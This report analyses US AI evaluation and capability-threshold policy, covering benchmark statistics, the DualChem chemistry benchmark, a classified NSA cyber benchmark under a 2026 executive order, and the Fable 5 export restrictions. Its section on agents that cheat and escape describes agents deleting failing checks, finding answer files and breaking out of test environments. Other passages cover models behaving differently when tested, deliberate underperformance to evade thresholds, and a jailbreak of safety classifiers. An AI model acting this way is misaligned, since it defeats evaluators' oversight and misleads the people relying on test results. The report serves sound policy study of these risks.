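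The network wants evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but it allows more flexibility with prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. Some differences are outside a laboratory's control. Cloud providers may run the same model at different numerical precision or let it read less text at once, and its answers can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. The network advises evaluators to record the provider and compare early results with published scores. CAISI did a similar check before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

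The guidance doesn't cover uplift studies, tests of safeguards, the special problems of testing agents, or how to interpret results. Most serious hacking tests use agents, so the international agreement offers the least guidance where legislators are most likely to need it. The network also lists two open questions that matter to a center with a small budget: whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, and which steps a tester should put first when money is short.

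The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes some of this. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the network mentions in a footnote. This requirement concerns the quality of the evidence and doesn't set a score at which a model counts as dangerous.

### One set of results, several scores

Two laboratories can calculate different scores from identical results. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and each laboratory asks every question five times. If a laboratory averages the attempts, the model scores 30 percent. If it counts a question as correct when any of the five attempts succeeds, the model scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If it requires at least three successes, the model scores about 16 percent. Only the second method would put the model above a legal threshold of 50 percent.

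The network advises evaluators to choose the method that fits their purpose and to document it. One success in five attempts is a reasonable standard for a hacking tool, because the hacker can see which attempt worked. It makes less sense for poison-making instructions, because an amateur may not be able to tell which of five answers is right.

The margin of error also depends on what the score is meant to describe. In AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 60 percent, with no margin of error. But another 100 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder, so the 95 percent interval for the wider class runs from about 50 to 70 percent. If the legal threshold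 were 55 percent, a laboratory measuring accuracy on the benchmark could be certain that the law covers the model, while one estimating accuracy on the wider class could report that it doesn't know.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends generalized linear mixed models for estimating the wider accuracy. These are close relatives of the method that the center used to estimate China's lag. The main difference is that a mixed model treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve. Averaging the AI model's chance of success over the whole curve gives the wider accuracy. In the paper's demonstration on 22 frontier models and three public benchmarks, mixed models often measured the uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

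A law about dangerous capability is presumably concerned with the wider class of questions, not one particular list. But a court would find the simpler score easier to understand, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that difficulty follows a bell curve.

### Hidden questions and NIST's new testbed

If a model memorized the answers to a fraction c of the questions in training and would answer a fraction p of the others correctly, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A model that would score 50 percent on unseen questions will therefore score 60 percent if it has memorized a fifth of the test. Under a capability threshold, a developer that wants to escape regulation could also use published questions to lower its model's score, by training the model to get them wrong while leaving its chemistry or hacking skills otherwise intact.

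In July 2026 NIST started a testing program with held-out data, which it calls sequestered. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST will add others. Participation is voluntary. A separate part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs the program and promises common data, metrics and scoring in its overview and road map (2026).

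None of the first tasks measures a dangerous capability, so the results won't help set a threshold. The arrangement is more promising. Having a government division hold the questions, do the scoring and treat every model the same way would remove several of the choices that lead two laboratories to different results. The center already uses held-out tests such as PortBench, but it has no comparable public program that any developer can enter.

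Keeping the questions secret creates a problem for a legal test, however, because a developer that disputes its score will want to see them, and once it has, the government may have to replace them. NIST could let independent experts inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, or publish each set after retiring it. Either approach would require a steady supply of new questions, which the center has begun to seek from a private company.

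### DualChem

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, announced a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the center signed in February 2025. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center and other government experts also helped decide the benchmark's scope and how to classify the questions.

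DualChem consists of 600 held-out questions on designing molecules, making and purifying them, and related laboratory work. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so that either an honest researcher or someone making a weapon might ask any of them. Scale tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50 percent accuracy. Sehwag (2026), who led the research, reported in *Introducing DualChem* that the best model reached about 67 percent.

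Scale also measured uplift. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry got about 32 percent of the tasks right on their own and about 48 percent with help from an AI model, which roughly doubled their odds of success. This uplift is more relevant to a capability threshold than the models' own accuracy. But the participants weren't complete novices, and answering questions is much easier than making a chemical in a laboratory. Sehwag's announcement also doesn't give the number of participants, so the 16-point gain is hard to weigh.

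The study also examined the models' judgment. They often identified a possible harmful use for a question but usually answered it anyway. Refusal was only weakly related to whether the model had identified a risk.

Answering a question after flagging it isn't necessarily a failure, since a model that refused every ambiguous question would be of little use to chemists. Refusals should depend on the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but "we actually don't see this dependency". The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings, so developers couldn't fix the problem just by making models refuse whatever they flag.

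A legislature could use DualChem to set a threshold for either capability or safeguards. A capability threshold would cover models whose accuracy exceeds some level, and a safeguard threshold would cover models that answer too many high-risk questions. A developer could stay under the safeguard threshold by adding a filter, without making the underlying model less capable. Users can run an open-weight model without the filter, so only the capability threshold would be of much use for those models.

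No known American threshold refers to chemical capabilities in a way that would make a DualChem score decisive.

### A test made by a supplier to the developers

Scale sells data to some of the companies whose models it tested. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026), Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, writes that data for training and testing frontier models carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Meta, which makes frontier models, also bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

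Scale could in principle make the test easier on its customers, or use a bad result to sell them more chemistry data. A leak of the questions is a more serious concern. If staff who wrote the test also worked on a developer's training data, something close to the hidden questions might reach that developer's next model. Scale doesn't sell to Chinese developers, so any leak would favor American models. There is no evidence that any of this has happened. Scale also reported that its customers' models detect a risk and answer anyway, which a supplier trying to please them would be unlikely to publish.

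There are also good reasons for the partnership, since writing 600 original questions takes many expert chemists and the center is small. But a company that writes a test used in law would have an interest in which models the law covers. FedScoop reported that Scale hopes to build similar tests in other subjects. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government should analyze the results and make the policy decisions.

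Before using DualChem in a rule, the center would also need to hold the official questions itself, commission some from chemists with no ties to Scale, and check whether models do worse on those than on Scale's. If American models did equally well on both sets, that would be good evidence against a leak.

### Agents that cheat and agents that escape

Hiding the questions doesn't help if an agent can find the answers during the test. The International Network lists ways models have gained or could gain undeserved points, such as searching online, deleting the checks that their code fails and finding solution files left in the test environment. It refers evaluators to the center's work on cheating and to a paper by the center and UK AISI on analyzing test logs. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it and using AI to search the logs for signs of cheating, with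 people checking a sample.

In a hacking test, cheating can be evidence of the ability the test is meant to measure. An agent that finds an answer file left in its folder has shown very little, but one that breaks out of the test environment to steal the answers may have shown more hacking skill than the official tasks required. If a threshold counted only valid solutions, both agents would score zero.

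PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* linked the new testbed to reports that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for such incidents. According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend that developers assume agents will find gaps in their security, keep detailed logs, shut down misbehaving agents, and check their containment before restarting. The agencies also ask developers to report incidents to the center and the National Security Agency.

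The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security. Events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting don't count. The definition would exclude the center's hijacking of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 but would probably include many of the unauthorized actions that UK AISI reported in 2026. A legislature could use it to require incident reports, but would have to clarify "significant". A rule that covered developers according to their number of incidents would reward those that looked for them least.

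### Two laboratories and one threshold

Suppose a statute covered any model that scored at least 50 percent on a test of dangerous chemistry "conducted in accordance with NIST guidance". Two competent laboratories could follow AI 800-2 and the international practices closely and still disagree about whether the same model reached 50 percent. For example, one might allow five attempts at each question and the other only one. A judge could see from their records why they disagreed, but would find no reason in the guidance to prefer either result.

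The legislature, or an agency acting for it, would therefore have to set the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of reasoning and the way of combining results. Elicitation is harder to standardize. A standard prompt would treat every model alike but miss much of some models' ability, as the center found when it removed Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics. If each laboratory wrote its own prompts, the more skilled laboratories would usually get higher scores. Since weak elicitation gives only a lower bound on ability, the law could let several approved laboratories test a model within a fixed budget and use the highest valid score. Using the highest score would put slightly too many models above the threshold by chance, but the legislature could offset this by raising the threshold a little.

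Some disagreement would remain even with identical procedures. If a model would score 52 percent on the whole class of questions, and each laboratory used its own random set of 600, each score would have a standard error of about 2 points. The laboratories' scores would fall on opposite sides of 50 percent about 27 percent of the time. At a true score of 60 percent, they would almost always agree. A statute could handle close cases by requiring a second test with more questions whenever a score fell within 4 points of the threshold.

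Using different hidden questions in each laboratory would limit the damage from a leak, but one set might be harder. Laboratories could correct for this by running the same reference models on both sets. If a reference model scores 45 percent on set A and 55 percent on set B, and the questions within each set are about equally hard, set B is easier by about 0.4 in log-odds, and a threshold of 50 percent on set A corresponds to 60 percent on set B. Examination boards use similar methods to compare different years' papers. The laboratories would need several reference models, because a single model might happen to be good at the topics in set B.

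Agreement between laboratories wouldn't prove that the threshold was set correctly. Before 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Any laboratory following the official procedure would have gotten the same wrong answer. The International Network warns that AI models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and that researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this when the model doesn't mention the test.

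NIST is also moving toward more varied tests. In August 2026 it published a draft framework to help organizations build their own evaluations instead of relying on uniform ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). That approach is sensible for a hospital choosing a chatbot, but a legal threshold requires the same test for every model. A legislature that wanted such a test would have to instruct NIST to write and maintain it, and provide the money to keep replacing the questions. DualChem came out 20 months after Scale and the center signed their agreement, and by then the best models could already answer two thirds of it.

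## The classified cyber threshold in the June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes a model's status depend on how well it hacks in government tests. The federal thresholds of 2023 and 2025 were based on training compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, leads these secret tests.

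In May the administration withdrew an earlier version of the order after technology executives had gathered at the White House for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, Jenner & Block, 2026). That version would have given the government 90 days with each model, and Trump worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI czar in March, dropped his opposition once the 90 days became 30. He also got the administration to keep the process voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). So the 30-day period seems to come from a negotiation rather than an estimate of how long it takes to test a model.

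### From a developer's request to a release

Section 3 of the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process measures models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The framework sets out the terms on which developers take part.

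A developer first asks the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer then gives early access to "other trusted partners", which it has selected together with the government, so that they can use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

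The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before public release. The period applies only to models that are already covered, so benchmarking must come first, and the order sets no time limit for that. Benchmark results from the middle of development can also go out of date, since a model that falls just short of the threshold in June might pass it after another month of training.

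Thirty days is longer than the week or two that METR and UK AISI have often had with a model before release. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore ignore the process, or take part and still release its model over officials' objections. The Brennan Center pointed out that nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the testers had finished or had agreed with the developer on a fix.

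However, the no-licensing clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models. A developer that declines to take part breaks no rule, but it still has to consider what the government could do under other laws.

The designation applies only "for the purposes of this order", so it doesn't change a developer's duties under any statute. Section 2 of the order also uses it, directing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The designation therefore treats a model as both risky enough to hold back and useful enough to give to defenders early.

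### Who decides

The order gives different officials a say at different stages.

| Official | Designing the benchmarks and framework | Determining what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | jointly responsible | not named |
| NSA director, for the Secretary of War | jointly responsible | decides |
| CISA director, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | jointly responsible | must be consulted |
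| National Cyber Director, for the White House Chief of Staff | must be consulted | must be consulted |
| President's science and technology assistant | must be consulted | must be consulted |
| NIST director, for the Commerce Secretary | must be consulted | not named |

The NSA director may also consult other representatives of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense).

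The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It describes how officials will determine the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the director. On a narrow reading, the director sets the threshold and somebody else could decide whether a particular model has crossed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray and the Federation of American Scientists both read the order as also giving the director the final decision on individual models. Their reading is more practical because the order names nobody else to make that decision.

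NIST's role is smaller than its experience would suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide to the order for members of Congress, lists NIST under the voluntary framework but not under the benchmarks. The order's text supports a slightly larger role, because the duty to consult NIST is stated before both tasks. On either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to ask NIST whether a particular score is precise enough to justify a designation, which is the kind of question NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics addresses.

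The order doesn't mention CAISI. The center's results could still reach the NSA, whose staff had helped with the o1 test, but no public document explains whether its scores count toward the threshold. By November the center had stopped publishing its research, and its acting director was also the head of NIST, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The order requires others to consult the head of NIST, so the center's results had at least one route into the design of the benchmarks.

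A good argument for putting the NSA in charge is that it attacks and defends real networks, so its staff should be better than almost anyone at judging whether a model's success on a test would carry over to a real target. However, Ropes & Gray observed that foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American intelligence agency, and that their own governments may object.

The other agencies may not provide much of a check. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all of its senior career officials by June 2026, according to the Brennan Center, which also doubted that the Treasury had the expertise to lead on AI risks. The order relies on existing appropriations, so it provides no new money for testing.

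### A capability threshold without a public number

A developer can't escape a capability threshold by training with less compute. But whether a model meets the threshold depends on the test, and the public doesn't know the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model can use or the passing mark.

Ropes & Gray warned that under the order, developers may not know before the test whether their model is covered, and that the criteria won't go through public comment. A threshold set by a legislature appears in a public bill. Opponents can testify against it, and developers can calculate in advance whether the law applies to them. An agency normally has to take comments on a regulation, as the Commerce Department did in 2024, and a court can overturn a rule that ignores the evidence. Nobody can enforce the order in court, because section 5 rules out any enforceable right.

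The NSA can, however, move its threshold quickly. The order requires officials to maintain the benchmarking process as well as develop it, so they can add harder tasks when models start to solve all the old ones. The 10^26 figure in federal rules, by contrast, did not change between 2023 and 2025. But because the NSA's threshold can move, outsiders can't interpret a change in the number of covered models. If the number fell from five to one in a year, the threshold might have risen, the newer models might have been weaker at hacking, or developers might have stopped asking.

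Secrecy could also bias the threshold upward. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer whose model is wrongly covered has a reason to complain and may have the assessment to support it. If the NSA wrongly leaves a model out, the banks and hospitals that someone might attack with it are at risk, but they will probably never see the assessment. An NSA director who hears only about models wrongly covered will be under pressure to raise the threshold.

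Large developers could probably work out roughly where the threshold is anyway. Suppose a company has its own hacking test whose scores closely track the NSA's, and it knows the threshold lies between 40 and 80 on its own scale. Each time it submits a version that scores in the middle of the remaining range, the yes-or-no answer halves that range. Five answers would narrow it to 40/2⁵, or 1.25 points. Real scores are noisier, and the NSA might refuse to test so many versions. But a company with many models would still learn far more than a start-up with one.

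### The framework of August 2026

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the framework had met its 1 August deadline and described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

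On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they knew too little about the terms.

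The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or were briefed on them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit, collects other details from press reports. According to those reports, officials from several parts of the administration would review the model for 30 days, during which the government would keep it in a high-security environment and log all access to it.

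The reported definition doesn't fit the order very well. The order refers to cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could also include biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard, so a model that can break into a bank's network in August may no longer be covered in December if a better model has come out, even though it can still break in. The NSA's benchmarks may also set a fixed minimum. If they don't, the framework could stop covering an ability just as it becomes common.

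The review might also make the tests less accurate. Company employees would reportedly have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. If that excludes the engineers who know how to get the best performance from it, the government's testers will have to work this out themselves, and the model's scores may be too low.

The exclusion of open-weight models is the biggest gap. The framework explicitly provides that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the consulting firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. That's fair, because a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer. The argument is much weaker for American developers of open-weight models, such as Nvidia. Nobody can recall an open-weight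 model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release is the last chance to find a problem while the developer can still act on it. Officials told companies that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

The exclusion also means the government has published little evidence about the models its threshold covers, because the center's public cyber reports in 2026 were mainly about open-weight Chinese models. Readers therefore can't use those reports to judge whether the NSA's threshold is set at a sensible level.

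### The lawsuit and the refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the complete text of the framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request*, 2026). The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the agencies to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of September.

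Protect Democracy mainly argued that the order classifies only the benchmarking method. Nothing in section 3 suggests that the 30-day access period or the choice of trusted partners would be secret. Protect Democracy also quoted a White House official who told Axios that the government wasn't "going to broadcast them to everyone" just because things were unclassified. That sounds like an admission that the framework was not classified.

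The group argued that the matter was urgent because California legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework. State senator Josh Becker supported the suit with a declaration.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) also urged Trump to publish the framework. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right had joined it.

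In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records, and on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the records. The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter and index, reports that the office had found 30 records totaling 60 pages.

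One record was the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government withheld it, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege that protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Another was a draft of the executive order dated 24 May. The other 28 were messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, and the government argued that these came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

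Some of these grounds are stronger than others. A company's customer list is normal to protect. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the official's remark in August suggested that the government had not classified the framework, though the remark may have been careless or the government may have classified the document later. The exemption for deliberations generally covers advice given before a decision, not the final policy, so it matters whether the 31 July document was the finished framework or a draft. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Mitchell in August that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records".

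The office also claimed that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe about the framework, since parts of it, such as the reported sentence about not restricting open models, would not help anyone attack a computer.

The index itself has some value as evidence. The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, and the index describes them as concerning pre-release access to "a covered model". The NSA may have had its threshold ready well before the deadline, officials may have treated models as covered before the process for deciding this was complete, or the office may have applied the term later, when it wrote the index. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed,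 and no later ruling is publicly known.

### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A realistic hacking benchmark might include a flaw in a widely used router that the manufacturer hasn't yet fixed, and publishing that task would reveal it. Even a list of the kinds of systems in the benchmark could show a foreign government where the NSA thinks American networks are weak, or which attack methods it knows. Developers could also train on published tasks.

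Keeping scores secret needs a separate argument. A criminal might use them to choose the best model for an attack, and this is a real concern once a model is on sale. But in July 2026, the month officials finished the framework, the center published detailed hacking scores for GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and joined UK AISI in publishing average results for leading American models. The government evidently considered at least some such scores safe enough to publish.

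The government has much less reason to hide the rules for taking part. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Defenders of the secrecy also pointed out that the framework was still evolving, but the government could publish the rules and label them provisional, just as NIST regularly publishes drafts of its guidance.

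The government could describe the threshold without revealing any tasks. For example, it could announce that the framework covers models able to break into a defended company network without human help. It could also publish how many models the NSA had tested and how many it had designated, and name them after their release. Legislators could then tell whether they and the NSA were worried about the same abilities, though these disclosures wouldn't let anyone rerun the tests.

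Critics from opposite political camps have also argued that the process amounts to licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Whether they are right depends on what happens to developers that refuse, and there is little evidence on that yet. If they are, the secrecy is a bigger problem, because a company can't easily comply with a requirement it hasn't seen. If the process is purely voluntary, it leaves gaps when major developers stay out or the criteria are too narrow, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

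### Assessors from outside the agencies

The Federation of American Scientists objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers as assessors, and named MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centers run by MITRE, Carnegie Mellon University and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The benchmarks would stay classified, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal program in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before agencies approve them.

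The gain from a second test would depend on how independently the assessors worked. Suppose the NSA's test misses one dangerous model in ten. If an assessor wrote its own tasks, also missed one in ten, and made mistakes unrelated to the NSA's, both would miss only one dangerous model in a hundred. If the assessor reran the NSA's tasks with the same software, it would make mostly the same mistakes, and the combined miss rate would stay close to one in ten. A second test would also flag more harmless models. If each test wrongly flagged one harmless model in ten, and those mistakes were unrelated, about 19 percent of harmless models would be flagged at least once, and officials would have to resolve those cases on a tight schedule.

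The research centers are independent of the companies because their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, but they are not independent of the government. The federation considered their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmarks an advantage. Those relationships could also make an assessor reluctant to report mistakes by the NSA, which sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor that reported to congressional committees as well as to the Defense Department would have less reason to withhold such findings.

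Checking individual models also wouldn't show whether the threshold is in the right place. To find that out, assessors would need permission to study what a capable attacker could do with models that fell just below it. They could do this after a model's release, when the 30-day limit would no longer apply.

The federation also wants NIST to consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. A water utility could then find out whether it qualified, and its competitors could see why it had gotten a model first. This part of the proposal is easier to carry out because the criteria need not mention any benchmark.

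The administration has since moved toward outside auditors through a separate agreement. On 3 December 2026 officials met the companies that had signed September's White House accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These auditors will work for the developers, and the announced terms don't give them access to the NSA's benchmarks. An auditor could therefore find that a new model was very good at hacking without knowing whether the government considered it a covered frontier model.

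## The 2026 restrictions on Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to restrict two AI models that were already in use. The order's voluntary framework was still seven weeks from completion. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the underlying model shortly before the restrictions, so the episode is a good case for examining whether its evidence changes what the government does.

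### From the launch to the recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

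Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed what followed, largely from unnamed people on both sides. On 11 June, during a call about something else, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a minor problem.

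A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity.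 *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement but set no criteria for doing so.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement without naming the company. OpenAI said it had previewed the models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a "small group of trusted partners", which it called a "short-term step". A week later the general release was still on hold, and OpenAI was in daily technical talks with officials, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Transformer reported in July that officials had since approved the general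 release.

The Commerce Department isn't known to have sent OpenAI a letter, so the company was probably free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, Under Secretary Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's process, according to S&P Global (2026).

Officials may have been treating GPT-5.6 as a covered frontier model. The government withheld messages about "a covered model" from Protect Democracy. Those messages began the day before OpenAI's announcement and concern access before release, which fits GPT-5.6 better than Mythos 5. If so, officials applied the order's label without publishing any result that explained it.

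### A license requirement without a threshold

Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a license for exports that the general rules might allow. Mayer Brown identified two legal grounds in it: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named the risk of the models reaching such users, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

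He identified the models by name, and no published passage or account of the letter mentions training compute, a benchmark score or a test by the center. BIS's January 2025 export rule had at least set a compute threshold that developers could check their models against. From the names alone, other developers could not calculate whether their own models would be restricted, and Anthropic had no target to meet.

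The legal basis was also disputed. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but BIS applied it to foreign nationals everywhere. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the controls ended after 18 days, so the court may never rule on these points.

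In a U.S. House of Representatives letter (2026) of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick which technical evaluations and red-team reports the decision was based on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had tested other models against the same standard. They asked for a reply by 26 June, but no reply is publicly known.

### The center's part

Transformer reported, without identifying its source, that the center "seems to have tested the model itself days before it was taken offline". The center's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. On the Monday after the letter, he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence, and attributed the decision to a contest among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and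 the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. An unnamed US official told Axios that Lutnick acted at Trump's direction.

Kessler, by contrast, testified that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that another part of the department does assessments, and named the center. No official has publicly come closer to crediting the center. But Kessler was describing which office does assessments, and he didn't disclose what the center had found about Fable 5 or whether Lutnick knew of it when he signed the letter.

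The timing suggests the center had little to do with imposing the controls. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday afternoon, so the center had about a day to examine Amazon's technique. Any tests it had done earlier in the week would mostly have measured the model's hacking skill, which Anthropic was already advertising. The two sides disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave the public access to that skill.

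Officials may also have had reasons that no test of Fable 5 could address. According to the White House's account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person for a similar explanation. That explanation would account for the restriction on Mythos 5, which the jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain because Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards.

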